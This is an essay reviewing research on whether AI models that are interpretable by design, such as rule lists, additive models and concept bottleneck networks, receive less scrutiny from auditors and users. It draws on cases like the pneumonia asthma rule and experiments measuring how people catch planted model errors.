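# Does Building a System to Be Interpretable by Design Weaken the Scrutiny It Receives?

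## What it means to build a system to be interpretable, and to scrutinise it

An AI system is interpretable by design when its builders intend the parts that a person can read to be the parts that produce the output. Examples include short lists of if-then rules, scorecards that add up points, and neural networks that first predict a handful of named concepts and then compute an answer from them. Advocates recommend such systems for decisions about health or liberty, largely because people can inspect them. But users, researchers and regulators who can see how a system works may feel that they have already checked it, and so test it less than they would test an opaque one. The parts they can see also may not be the parts that determine the output.

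*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) presents a model small enough to state in full. It predicts whether a defendant in Broward County, Florida, will reoffend within two years. The prediction is yes for men aged 18 to 20, yes for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, yes for anyone with more than three, and no for everybody else. The algorithm that produced it, CORELS, searches the rule lists that can be built from a given set of conditions and certifies that no other list does better on the training data, counting both errors and length. Its lists are about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool for the same task whose workings outsiders cannot see. Anyone can read the list above and find oddities in it. A woman with two prior offences, for example, gets a "no" at 20, a "yes" at 22 and a "no" again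 at 24. But reading the list doesn't show how often it is wrong, or about whom. The question is whether people who can read a model this easily still go to the trouble of measuring its errors.

### Designed in, or explained afterwards

Interpretability by design is usually contrasted with post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method explains a model's output after training. LIME and SHAP, two common post-hoc methods, vary the inputs to a finished model, record how the outputs change, and estimate from this how much each input mattered. The estimate can be wrong about the model. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two approaches by a causal test. A design is intrinsically interpretable if its readable components are part of the computation, so that changing them changes the output. A LIME chart fails this test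 because redrawing it would not change the prediction. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues from this difference that serious decisions call for models that are interpretable from the start.

The distinction is less sharp than the test suggests. Gao and colleagues still count as intrinsic some designs in which information also bypasses the readable part, and they describe these as giving up some fidelity for better performance. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, argue that opacity is a matter of degree and depends on what the observer already knows. They define explainability as reasoning applied to transparent information, in light of background knowledge and in a particular context, which succeeds only when somebody understands.

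Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, extend this point to systems that are interpretable by design. A small decision tree is easy to follow. A very large one is equally transparent, because every branch is visible, but it is too big for anyone to understand. An algorithm can make the tree understandable again by extracting the few rules that matter for a given case, but this happens after training, much like a post-hoc explanation. Similarly, a linear model with only a few terms has simple arithmetic, but if its inputs are numerical codes from another network, the quantities mean nothing to a reader. *GFGE* (2026), a framework for unifying explanation methods, likewise defines a model's interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the mechanisms relevant to a question. It adds that interpretability is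 a capacity and guarantees neither fidelity nor any benefit to the user.

"Interpretable" always means interpretable to someone in particular. The engineer who can read a model and the nurse or judge who acts on its output are often different people, so calling the model interpretable may reassure the nurse even if only the engineer can read it.

### Five families of model

A **rule list** is a chain of conditions in which the first one that holds determines the prediction, as in the Broward County example. A decision tree checks one fact at a time and branches on its value, so each path through it amounts to a rule. Every rule list is a decision tree, and any tree can be rewritten as a rule list. A scorecard adds up points instead of branching, and a doctor can calculate the total by hand. A hypothetical scorecard for sleep apnoea might give two points for loud snoring, two for high blood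 pressure and one for being over 50, and refer patients who score four or more for tests.

**Additive models** also sum separate contributions, but each contribution is a curve instead of a fixed number of points. The model is F(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, where each function f takes one input. A model of diabetes risk could have one curve for blood glucose, one for age and one for weight. To follow a prediction, a person finds the patient's place on each curve and adds up the heights. Some versions add terms for pairs of inputs, which improve the fit but are harder to read. In others, a small neural network learns each curve. The network is opaque, but a person can still plot everything it does because it has only one input.

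**Concept bottleneck models** suit raw data such as images, where single pixels mean nothing. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built one to grade arthritis from knee x-rays. A network g turns the image x into ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and a smaller network f turns those ten values into a severity grade. The prediction is therefore f(g(x)). A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image can overwrite that value, and f then computes a new grade. Builders can train g and f separately, one after the other, or together. Joint training uses a weight to balance accurate concepts against accurate grades, so the grading objective also helps shape the concepts. Some later versions add a side channel, a route from image to answer that bypasses the concepts. Even without one, a concept value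 can carry more information about the answer than its name implies, which researchers call leakage.

**Prototype networks** classify an image by comparing its parts with stored examples. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet, in *This Looks Like That*. The network first converts a photograph, such as one of a bird, into a grid of numerical descriptions, one for each region. The next layer scores how closely those regions match a set of learned prototypes, and a final linear layer weighs the scores to pick a species. Training ties each prototype to a patch of a real training photograph, so a person can compare, for example, one bird's head with another's. The training labels cover only the whole image and don't mark parts such as heads or wings. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of such models, lists the reasons for considering ProtoPNet interpretable: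 the last layer is simple, the decision rests on the prototypes alone, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The architecture ensures the first two, but someone has to check whether the prototypes are meaningful.

**Neural-symbolic hybrids** use a network for recognition and explicit logic for reasoning. In the standard toy case, from *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), a network reads two handwritten digits and a written rule adds them. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Anyone can read that rule, but not how the network recognises a pedestrian. Builders usually have no labels for the individual symbols, so they train the system only on the final answer.

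In a rule list, a scorecard or an additive model, the readable part normally covers every step from the input to the answer. In the other families, an ordinary neural network sits between the raw input and the part that people read. For concept-based models, *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) also distinguishes whether a prediction draws only on quantities that a person understands from whether the step from those quantities to the answer is understandable. A model can fully meet the second condition without meeting the first at all. For example, if a side channel carries the answer in a single unlabelled number and a linear layer copies that number to the output, the last step is perfectly clear but the concepts play no part.

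### Four ways of looking for faults

Scrutiny here means any effort to find faults in a system. The word "audit" loosely covers much of this work, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) found no widely adopted norms for AI audits as of January 2024. It helps to sort the work by what the examiner does.

**Reading** means inspecting the rules, curves, weights or code. It can expose an input that should not be there, a predicted risk that falls where it should rise, or a programming error. *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (Abebe, Hardt and colleagues, 2022) describes the limits of reading for programs that American prosecutors use as evidence, such as those that assess how well a defendant's DNA fits a mixed sample from a crime scene. A reviewer can confirm from the source code that the program implements its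 statistical model correctly, but must run the program to learn much about how often it errs. Reading can also fail to show what a model is unfit for. Angelino and colleagues warn that their rule lists are unsuitable for making policy, because the lists are not causal models and do not account for the consequences of false alarms, but a reader could not learn this from the three rules themselves.

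**Output testing** supplies the missing error rates. The examiner runs cases with known answers through the system and counts the mistakes, overall and for particular groups. The procedure is the same for a scorecard and a deep network, which is one reason *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats the ability to query a system as the minimum access any auditor should have. Output testing covers only the cases someone thought to include, so it can miss rare failures. Casper and colleagues also point out that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased.

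In an **adversarial audit**, the examiner tries to make the system fail. Abebe and colleagues take the idea from criminal defence lawyers, whose duty is to attack the prosecution's evidence, and propose that the defence should choose both the test inputs and the measure of error. For example, the defence might test how often a DNA program wrongly includes people from the defendant's demographic group. Abebe and colleagues have reason to distrust less adversarial tests, since the chief executive of the company that makes one such program, TrueAllele, co-authored seven of eight validation studies of it. AI developers call a similar practice red-teaming, which *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) defines as testing in which testers take the role of an attacker.

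How much such an examiner can find depends on their access to the system. An examiner who can only query it has to guess which inputs will cause damage. Access to a network's weights and internal activity allows more efficient attacks, and access to training data and documentation lets the examiner trace a fault to its origin. If the system is interpretable by design, the examiner can also attack its explanations by looking for inputs where the stated reason differs from the real one.

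**Monitoring in use** detects changes after a system is released. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, lists its purposes as confirming that a system works in real conditions, tracking drift and unforeseen outputs, and noticing unexpected consequences of using the system in a new setting. The report focuses on generative AI, but its reasoning also applies to a three-line rule list. If the police in Broward County began to record minor offences differently, the list's predictions would get worse even though its rules were still just as readable. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), the European Union's AI Act requires assessment before a high-risk system reaches the market and monitoring afterwards.

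Readable structure makes a system much easier to inspect, and it may help an adversary decide where to probe. It does almost nothing to reduce the work of collecting cases with known answers or following up results for years, which are the checks people would skip if inspecting the system's structure came to seem sufficient.

### Three separate claims

The suspicion that interpretable design weakens scrutiny contains several claims, and each needs its own evidence.

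We can test directly whether people check interpretable systems less than opaque ones by giving two groups the same model, letting only one group see inside, and counting the errors each group catches. To compare scrutiny by researchers, we can count how often papers on interpretable architectures report the attacks and stress tests that are routine elsewhere. To compare scrutiny by regulators, we can look at what the law demands of each kind of system. These comparisons are harder to interpret than an experiment because interpretable models are often smaller and do simpler jobs, and either fact could explain lighter testing on its own.

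The claim that *people check interpretable systems less than the risk warrants* does not follow from the claim about relative effort, because less checking is sometimes reasonable. The Broward County list distinguishes three age bands, two sexes and three ranges of prior offences. That makes eighteen possible cases, so an auditor can write out its entire behaviour on an index card, which no one can do for a deep network. Comparison with opaque systems also doesn't show how much checking is enough, since people may test those too little as well. Supporting the claim requires a record of faults that remained in systems after they were put into use, did harm, and would have been found by a test that someone could feasibly have run.

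*A system does not always use the structure it displays.* This problem concerns machines rather than people, and an examiner can test for it by intervening. The examiner can change a concept's value and see whether the output changes accordingly, or switch off a side channel and compare predictions. Debot and Marra propose scoring the second test by the share of cases in which the prediction stays the same. Such tests show that the output depends on the concept, but not whether the concept is labelled correctly. A value labelled "bone spur" could affect the grade while tracking something else in the image. Koh and colleagues accept that correcting a concept makes sense only as far as the predicted concepts match the true ones. They estimate the match from accuracy on images kept out of training, but note that those images may share the training set's biases.

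Any of these can hold without the others. A rule list always uses its stated structure, because it computes its output by applying its rules, but an agency may still deploy it without recording its errors. A concept bottleneck model may bypass its concepts even in a laboratory where everyone tests it thoroughly. The bad combination is a system that does not use its stated structure and people who check it mainly by reading that structure, because what they read then has little to do with the output.

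## Why a visible structure could raise or lower scrutiny

Advocates of interpretable design expect readable models to receive more scrutiny, while critics worry they will receive less. Both arguments depend on how people behave, which the architecture alone does not determine.

### The argument for more scrutiny

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin argues roughly that people can trace an interpretable model's bad prediction to the rule or data that caused it, because the parts they can read do the computing. With an opaque model and a separate explainer, they have two models to debug. On her argument, people who can trace errors more easily will catch more of them, and using an interpretable model often sacrifices little or no accuracy when the data consist of meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests.

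Rudin mostly assumes that people will use an interpretable model to catch errors, and supports this from experience. In one project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The significant gains came from interpreting the models and then correcting the data, or a false assumption about how the data were generated. But the people reading these models were specialists whose job was to improve them, and a judge or a nurse may not look as closely.

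Rudin also points to COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting reoffending. It ignores how serious the current crime is, and many judges may not know this. It needs more than 130 inputs, so if each entry has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms contain at least one error. For the Broward County rule list, which needs only age, sex and prior offences, the figure is about 3%, and a defence lawyer can recompute the answer by hand. Rudin thinks, judging by COMPAS's documentation, that it would itself count as interpretable if its owner published the formula, so part of the remedy is simply disclosure.

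### The asthma rule

The most persuasive case for reading models comes from medicine. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which is essentially a weighted sum. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as riskier than a random patient who survived.) But a rule learner produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

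In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a 2017 account of the project, Caruana recalls asking the doctors about this rule. They thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatics the care that lowered their death rate.

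An ordinary accuracy test would not have caught this. The patients in the test set had received the same kind of care as those in the training set, so rating asthmatics as low risk improved the model's score.

The 2015 paper says that the neural networks had "certainly" learned the pattern too, though Caruana (2017) says only "probably" in his slides. The team knew ways to remove the asthma problem from a network, such as retraining it without asthmatics, but rejected the networks because nobody could tell what else they had learned. If pregnant women also received aggressive care, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The team instead went ahead with logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern but could be corrected by changing one weight.

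Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the old datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, and trained an additive model that included ten terms for pairs of inputs. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly above the 0.846 of a random forest, an opaque method that combines many decision trees. Its graphs showed the asthma pattern again. They also showed chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowering the predicted risk, perhaps for the same reason. The 1990s project had recognised neither problem. The graph for heart rate showed that the records held no values between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had entered zero for every patient they considered normal.

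This is strong evidence that reading a model can reveal faults that accuracy tests miss, but weaker evidence that people will find them. The earlier team chose logistic regression because they could read it, and if its weights for chest pain and lung disease also had the wrong sign, they overlooked the problem. Larger models are also harder to read. For a second task, predicting which patients would soon return to hospital, the additive model had more than 4,000 terms, and the paper examines only the top six for each of three patients.

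Readers also need to know what a model is for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the pneumonia model works well for a health insurer, which wants to predict deaths under the care patients actually get. The model needs repair before doctors use it to choose that care.

### The argument for less scrutiny

Opacity was useful in the pneumonia project because it made the team suspicious. The team rejected the neural networks because it could not see inside them, even though it had not confirmed any faults. A readable model does not provoke that suspicion, and critics think losing it may outweigh the benefit of being able to read the model. They argue that people stop investigating once they feel they understand something, and that a readable model, or just the label "interpretable", can produce this feeling before anyone has tested the model,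 so faults that only a test would reveal stay in it.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021) that people treat the feeling of clarity as a signal that they have looked into a matter enough, so they may stop before they find the flaws. Nguyen is mainly concerned with manipulators who fake clarity, but real clarity can have the same effect. A reader who understands how a three-rule list works may mistake that understanding for knowledge of how well it performs.

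Some evidence suggests that visible detail reassures people about AI. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, describe a common belief that interpretable networks are more robust to errors and manipulation, which nobody has comprehensively verified. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, found that displaying a chatbot's internal traits raised users' trust without changing how they revised its instructions. The effect may depend largely on whether the details shown are relevant to the model's fault. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, found that fewer people noticed a model's bias when given accurate but irrelevant details about the model. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) found that people perceived slightly more bias and trusted models slightly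 less when shown explicitly how much each input mattered and in which direction.

*The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) defends interpretable design in medicine but does not accept its intuitive appeal as evidence. Medical models need to work outside the conditions they were trained in and help clinicians decide well. According to Grote, transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to generalise, although opacity makes it harder for auditors to assess whether the model will.

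Grote also distinguishes a strong form of interpretable design, which uses simple models such as decision trees, from a moderate form, which builds readable components into a deep network. Grote favours the moderate form because simple models are unlikely to match deep networks at tasks such as reading medical images. The main example is a network that assesses breast lesions by comparing them with learned prototypes. Its AUC was about 0.84, compared with 0.91 for radiologists. Grote notes that researchers still had to establish whether the network reduced diagnostic errors or gave developers better control.

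The pneumonia case therefore supports Grote's preferred designs less than the shared label suggests. Its lessons come from models that a person can read all the way from input to output, and a deep network with readable components can't be read that way. Grote even questions whether a map of the important image regions is any more faithful when designers build it into a network's last layers than when they add it on top.

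Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that trust does not require interpretability. Trusting a model means trusting it to fulfill what Shen calls a contract: a set of tasks, a distribution of data and a standard of success. Anyone who can run the model at will can test it on those tasks and data without seeing inside it. Shen also argues that seeing inside is not enough once models become complex. Programmers test important software even after reading the code, and drugs must go through trials even when the theory behind them looks sound.

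This works if someone can state the contract and obtain the data for it. For pneumonia, the data would be deaths among asthmatics whom doctors had sent home, and no hospital could ethically collect that data. Someone could have given the neural network two otherwise identical patients, one with asthma, and compared the predicted risks. But they first had to think to ask about asthma, and they thought of it because they had read the rule.

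Shen concedes that reading a model requires little or no data and can help people who have not yet defined exactly what they want from it. Reading is much better at exposing weaknesses than at establishing that a model will perform well. If an image classifier recognises chocolate sauce by the spoon beside it, it will probably fail when there is no spoon. A reader therefore learns more from finding a fault than from finding none, and a person who relies on the label "interpretable" has not checked for faults.

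### Replies open to Rudin

Rudin can accept most of these points. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) states as a principle that interpretable models do not necessarily create trust and could also "enable distrust". Such models let people decide whether to trust them. On this view, a nurse who becomes less careful on hearing the word "interpretable" is misusing the model. But the principle describes what readers are able to do, so it doesn't answer the critics' complaint about how readers actually behave.

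Users may be right to check an interpretable model less, because its builders have already done much of the checking during construction. Rudin and colleagues say that people who build an interpretable model invariably discover problems in the data, which delays deployment but improves the result. But a buyer cannot tell from the label "interpretable" whether the builders did this work.

Rudin's position is also compatible with testing. She bases her claim that the three-rule list matches COMPAS on measured error rates. She also suggests a mandate that would bar black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well, and applying it would require measuring both models. But test scores can mislead. Rudin and colleagues cite a fertility-medicine model whose reported AUC was too high because the sample included many obvious cases. Being able to inspect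 a model matters more when people can't trust its score.

Rudin also sees a trend in medicine towards "blind acceptance" of opaque models, which would make the scrutiny they receive a poor benchmark for how much checking is enough.

### An illustration: one auditor's decision

*Unpacking the Black Box* (2021) models a regulator who can either restrict companies to simple prediction functions, which the regulator understands completely, or allow complex ones and oversee them through simple descriptions. The following illustration, with invented numbers, is about whether an auditor who could understand a model would make the effort to check it.

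Suppose the auditor checks a system when p × d × L is greater than c, where p is the probability the auditor assigns to a serious fault, d is the chance that the check would find it, L is the loss that finding it would prevent, and c is the value of the resources the check uses, in the same units as L.

| Model | p | d | L | c | p × d × L | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | 0.20 | 0.5 | 100 | 8 | 10 | Check |
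| Readable, same belief | 0.20 | 0.8 | 100 | 3 | 16 | Check |
| Readable, label lowers belief | 0.03 | 0.8 | 100 | 3 | 2.4 | Don't check |

Readability means the check takes less effort and is more likely to succeed, so an auditor whose suspicion, p, stayed the same would have more reason to check than before. This example puts Rudin's argument in numbers. The label reverses the decision only by lowering p. The auditor stops checking the readable model when p falls below 3/80, or 0.0375, so the label must remove more than four-fifths of the original suspicion.

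The true probability of a fault determines whether the auditor is wrong to stop. If it really is 0.03, skipping the check is sensible. If it is 0.15, the check was worth 12 and the auditor has given up a net gain of 9. In that case the risk did fall, from 0.20 to 0.15, but the auditor's estimate of it fell much further. Reduced scrutiny is a mistake only when the estimate falls further than the risk and the error changes the decision. An auditor who put the probability at 0.05 would also be too optimistic, but would still check.

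An auditor who starts from the true probability of 0.15, makes the check and finds nothing should lower the estimate to about 0.034, assuming that the check never raises false alarms. Because of the label, the auditor already holds roughly the same estimate, about 0.03, without having made the check.

Even so, an unchecked readable model can be better than a checked opaque one. The unchecked readable model has an expected loss of 15. If the opaque model's true fault probability is 0.20, its total loss is 18, made up of 8 for the check and an expected loss of 10 that remains afterward. The readable model's total would be only 6 if the auditor checked it. Evidence that people check readable models too little would therefore not show that they should go back to opaque ones.

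The result looks worse for checks that readability does not make easier, such as measuring error rates. If d stays at 0.5 and c at 8, the auditor stops testing once p falls below 0.16. A slight reassurance that lowers p from 0.20 to 0.15 is therefore enough to stop the test, and if the true risk is still 0.20, the auditor has skipped a test worth 10 to save 8. The same reassurance would not stop the auditor from reading the model, so the system could still be read carefully while nobody measured how often it was wrong. Laws that exempt simple systems from testing create a similar risk for a whole class of systems.

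## Whether people catch fewer errors when they can see inside a model

Several experiments bear on whether people catch fewer errors in a model when they can see how it works. Most use tables of data about flats, incomes or bicycle hire. Some study models that are interpretable by design, others study post-hoc explanations, and a few include both. Results about one do not necessarily apply to the other.

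### The same model, with and without its weights

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 online workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They registered their hypotheses before collecting data. Participants estimated the selling prices of flats on Manhattan's Upper West Side with help from a linear regression, which is interpretable by design. Its simple version adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracts $260,000. A longer version keeps those weights and includes six other features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway.

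Some participants saw the model's weights and others saw only its prediction, but everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat. With one exception, the two versions gave the same prediction for every flat after rounding to the nearest $100,000, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model. In the first two experiments, another group had no model.

In those two experiments, participants practised on ten flats and then assessed twelve more. For each of the twelve, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The last two flats tested whether participants would catch the model's errors. The model ignores how many bathrooms a flat has relative to its bedrooms, so it overprices small flats with many bathrooms. One of the two was a real flat with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. It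 had sold for $649,000, but the simple model values it at $700,000 + $750,000 − $260,000, or $1.19 million. The other was an invented flat with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, which both versions priced at about $1.5 million.

Seeing the weights helped people predict the model. Those who saw the simple version guessed its output better than the other groups by about 0.9 standard deviations in the first experiment. The gap was about 1.0 in the second, which repeated the first with prices cut to typical American levels. (These effect sizes, and those in the table below, are conversions of the paper's test statistics.)

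Seeing inside the model did not make people follow it more closely on ordinary flats. The researchers had expected people to follow the simple visible model more closely than the complex hidden one. The difference was below 0.1 standard deviations in all three experiments that measured it, and never statistically significant. Following the model would have improved people's predictions, because on ordinary flats it was more accurate than the people who adjusted its predictions.

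On the three-bathroom flat, people who could see the weights corrected the inflated price less. The paper's variance tables imply an average gap of about $37,000 on a prediction of $1.5 million in the first experiment, and about $7,000 on a prediction of $150,000 in the second.

| Experiment | People compared | Shortfall in correction when weights are visible (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
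| 1. New York prices | 998 | 0.19 |
| 2. Prices cut to a tenth | 598 | 0.34 |
| 3. People price every flat before seeing the model | 802 | 0.01 |
| 4. No warning about odd flats | 397 | 0.37 and 0.35 (two flats) |
| 4. Warning about odd flats | 403 | 0.00 and 0.16 (the same two flats) |

These effects are modest. With a gap of 0.35, there is about a 60% chance that a random person who cannot see the weights will correct the price further than a random person who can. The results for the two-bathroom flat were less consistent. The groups did not differ reliably in how far they moved from the model's figure, but in both experiments the people who saw the weights gave less accurate prices.

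People with no model priced that flat more accurately than people who had one, whether or not those with a model could see its weights. The researchers suspect that people anchored on the model's estimate, starting from it and adjusting too little.

### Distraction or misplaced trust

In the third experiment, people priced all twelve flats before they learned that a model existed. They then saw its predictions and could revise their own. This time, people who could see the weights corrected the model as well as everyone else.

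Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that people who had already priced a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms had looked at it before the model's weights could distract them. The second is that they adjusted from their own earlier price. In the first two experiments, people had instead just guessed what the model would predict. Those who could see the weights guessed its inflated prediction well, so they may have started from a higher number.

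The fourth experiment dropped the step in which people guessed the model's output, and the gap came back at full size, so anchoring on that guess can't be the whole explanation. Half the participants also saw a red message on the odd flats, which pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account. With the message, people corrected the model more, and the gap between visible and hidden weights disappeared on the 726-square-foot flat. On a second invented flat, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the gap fell from 0.35 to 0.16. The remaining gap is not statistically significant, but the fall could also be due to chance.

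The researchers conclude that visible weights overload people with information, so they don't notice when a flat is unusual. In the auditor's calculation, p × d × L, this overload lowers d, the chance that a check finds the fault, whereas misplaced trust lowers p, the suspicion that prompts the check.

Several results favour overload over trust as the explanation. If visible weights made people trust the model, they should have followed it more closely on ordinary flats too. They did not, and people who saw all eight weights strayed further from its predictions than the other groups did. In the first experiment, people said they were more confident in the simple visible model than in the complex hidden one, but only by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. That difference nearly vanished in the second experiment, while the failure to correct the model on the unusual flat grew.

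However, the case for overload is not conclusive. Two weights are not much to read, and people who saw eight were not clearly worse at catching the error than people who saw two. "Distraction" may be a better word, because the weights show how the model reached $1.5 million but draw attention to its arithmetic and away from how strange the flat is. This reading fits Correll and colleagues' finding that accurate but irrelevant details make people less likely to notice bias. The red message is also an ambiguous test, because it tells people both where to look and to doubt the prediction, which would have helped people who were distracted as well as people who trusted the model too much.

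A pilot for the third experiment suggests another mechanism. People priced a flat, saw the model's prediction for it, revised their price and moved on to the next. Those who could see the model's two weights gave first estimates closer to its predictions, apparently because they had picked up its arithmetic from earlier flats. This is useful if the model is right, but a reviewer who has learned to estimate prices using the model's method is no longer an independent check on it and will tend to miss whatever it leaves out.

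### Data scientists and planted faults

Those participants were members of the public, whereas Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied data scientists in *Interpreting Interpretability*. They planted faults in American census records from 1994 for the data scientists to find, trained models on the records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and watched 11 employees of a large technology company examine a model and answer questions about it. Six used an additive model, and five used the post-hoc method SHAP to examine an opaque model of almost the same accuracy.

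| Fault | Found by (of 11) |
|---|---|
| Age 38 entered for a tenth of high earners, so predicted income jumps at 38 | 4 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 |
| Two columns holding the same information about education | 3 |
| Working hours cut into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| Data from 1994, perhaps out of date | 10 |
| Too few misclassified cases to show how to improve the model | 8 |

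The scoring was generous, since any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as finding the fault. The paper does not break these counts down by tool, and the groups of five and six were too small for a breakdown to mean much.

The data scientists did best when the question pointed to the problem, such as when the researchers asked outright whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today. To notice any of the first four faults in the table, people had to become suspicious of a chart on their own, and no more than four people did so for any one fault. The red message also worked by telling people where to look.

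The jump at age 38 is this study's closest parallel to the asthma rule. Like that rule, it came from how the data arose, and the charts showed it plainly. Four people flagged it, so charts can expose such faults to people who are inclined to be suspicious. But one user of the additive model looked at the jump and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The same person called the tool very transparent and said that this increased their trust in it. This is only one person's remark, but it is an example of misplaced trust rather than distraction. The study had no group working without a tool, so it cannot show whether these people would have found more faults without one.

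Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data and models. About half saw the real charts. The rest saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to matter most.

Users of the additive model read its charts more accurately than SHAP users read theirs, and with less mental effort. They also doubted the underlying model more than SHAP users did when the charts were nonsensical. But this doubt did not make them more cautious about using the model. About two-thirds of all respondents rated it above the midpoint for readiness to deploy, and the ratings did not differ significantly between real and nonsensical charts or between tools.

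Many respondents did not understand the charts. For each of three types of chart, fewer than 6% could accurately say what the scores on its axis represented. Some came up with plausible explanations instead, including one who said a set of nonsensical charts made "actual sense". Respondents with more machine learning experience gave somewhat lower deployment ratings, which is a reason to expect professional auditors to do better than this sample.

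### Ready-made charts against doing the work

Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, added the missing comparison group, which had an opaque model and no ready-made explanations. The other groups had an additive model or SHAP, with either fixed charts or an interactive dashboard. The study gave all 119 practitioners the census task and five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model, such as which feature they would remove and why the model had misclassified someone.

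| What people had | Kind of interpretability | Correct answers | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque model, no ready-made charts | None supplied | 59% | 19.7 |
| Additive model, fixed charts | By design | 44% | 3.9 |
| Additive model, interactive dashboard | By design | 41% | 3.3 |
| SHAP, fixed charts | Post-hoc | 42% | 4.6 |
| SHAP, interactive dashboard | Post-hoc | 42% | 4.6 |

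People with ready-made charts worked about five times faster but scored 15 to 18 percentage points lower. The results were almost the same whether the charts came from a model that was interpretable by design or from a post-hoc method. The groups with charts did little better than the 40% expected from random guessing, since two of the five options for each question counted as correct.

Kaur and colleagues explain the result by satisficing, or settling for an answer that seems good enough. Interactive dashboards, which the team had hoped would make people think harder, did not prevent it. People found them more tiring than fixed charts and still answered quickly. Experience with machine learning did not prevent satisficing either, though people who had spent more hours with such tools were slightly less likely to pick a wrong answer that a chart made look obvious.

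Two weaknesses limit this experiment as evidence that seeing inside a model makes professionals careless. First, the questions included wrong answers that the researchers had written to look right to someone glancing at a chart, and people without charts had less reason to fall for them. Second, the comparison group also looked inside its model. Its members had hints and links to useful code, and they read documentation and wrote their own analyses far more often than the other group. So the experiment mainly compares people who were given a view of the model with people who had to build one. It shows a drawback of convenience that a readable model shares with any tool that supplies finished charts.

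That drawback still matters for an auditor because the main practical advantage of a readable model is that it takes little time to inspect, and in this experiment the people who spent little time understood less. They were also more confident than the group without charts, although across the whole sample less confident people tended to give more correct answers.

### When seeing more helps

A more recent test of a model that is interpretable by design found a small difference in the opposite direction. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to predict hourly demand for rental bicycles and paid a bonus for accuracy. Everyone could get help from an additive model with six features, such as temperature and time of day, and about half saw its curve for each feature before they began. Those who saw the curves were off by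 an average of 108.8 bicycles, compared with 115.9 for those who did not.

The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The data are roughly compatible with anything from an increase in error of 4 bicycles to a decrease of 19. People who saw the curves did better under each of three rules about how far they could adjust the model's prediction, which makes a small benefit a little more plausible. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that reliably testing for such a small effect would require 1,289 people.

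The bicycle study measured accuracy over a run of ordinary cases and planted no errors, so it does not contradict the results for odd flats. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also found little difference between simple visible models and hidden ones on ordinary flats. The bicycle study also found little sign that seeing inside a model makes people trust it more. Among participants who had to decide whether to use the model, 64% of those who saw the curves chose it, against 60% of the others. Letting people adjust the prediction by up to 50 bicycles had a much larger effect, raising the share who chose the model from 51% to 74%.

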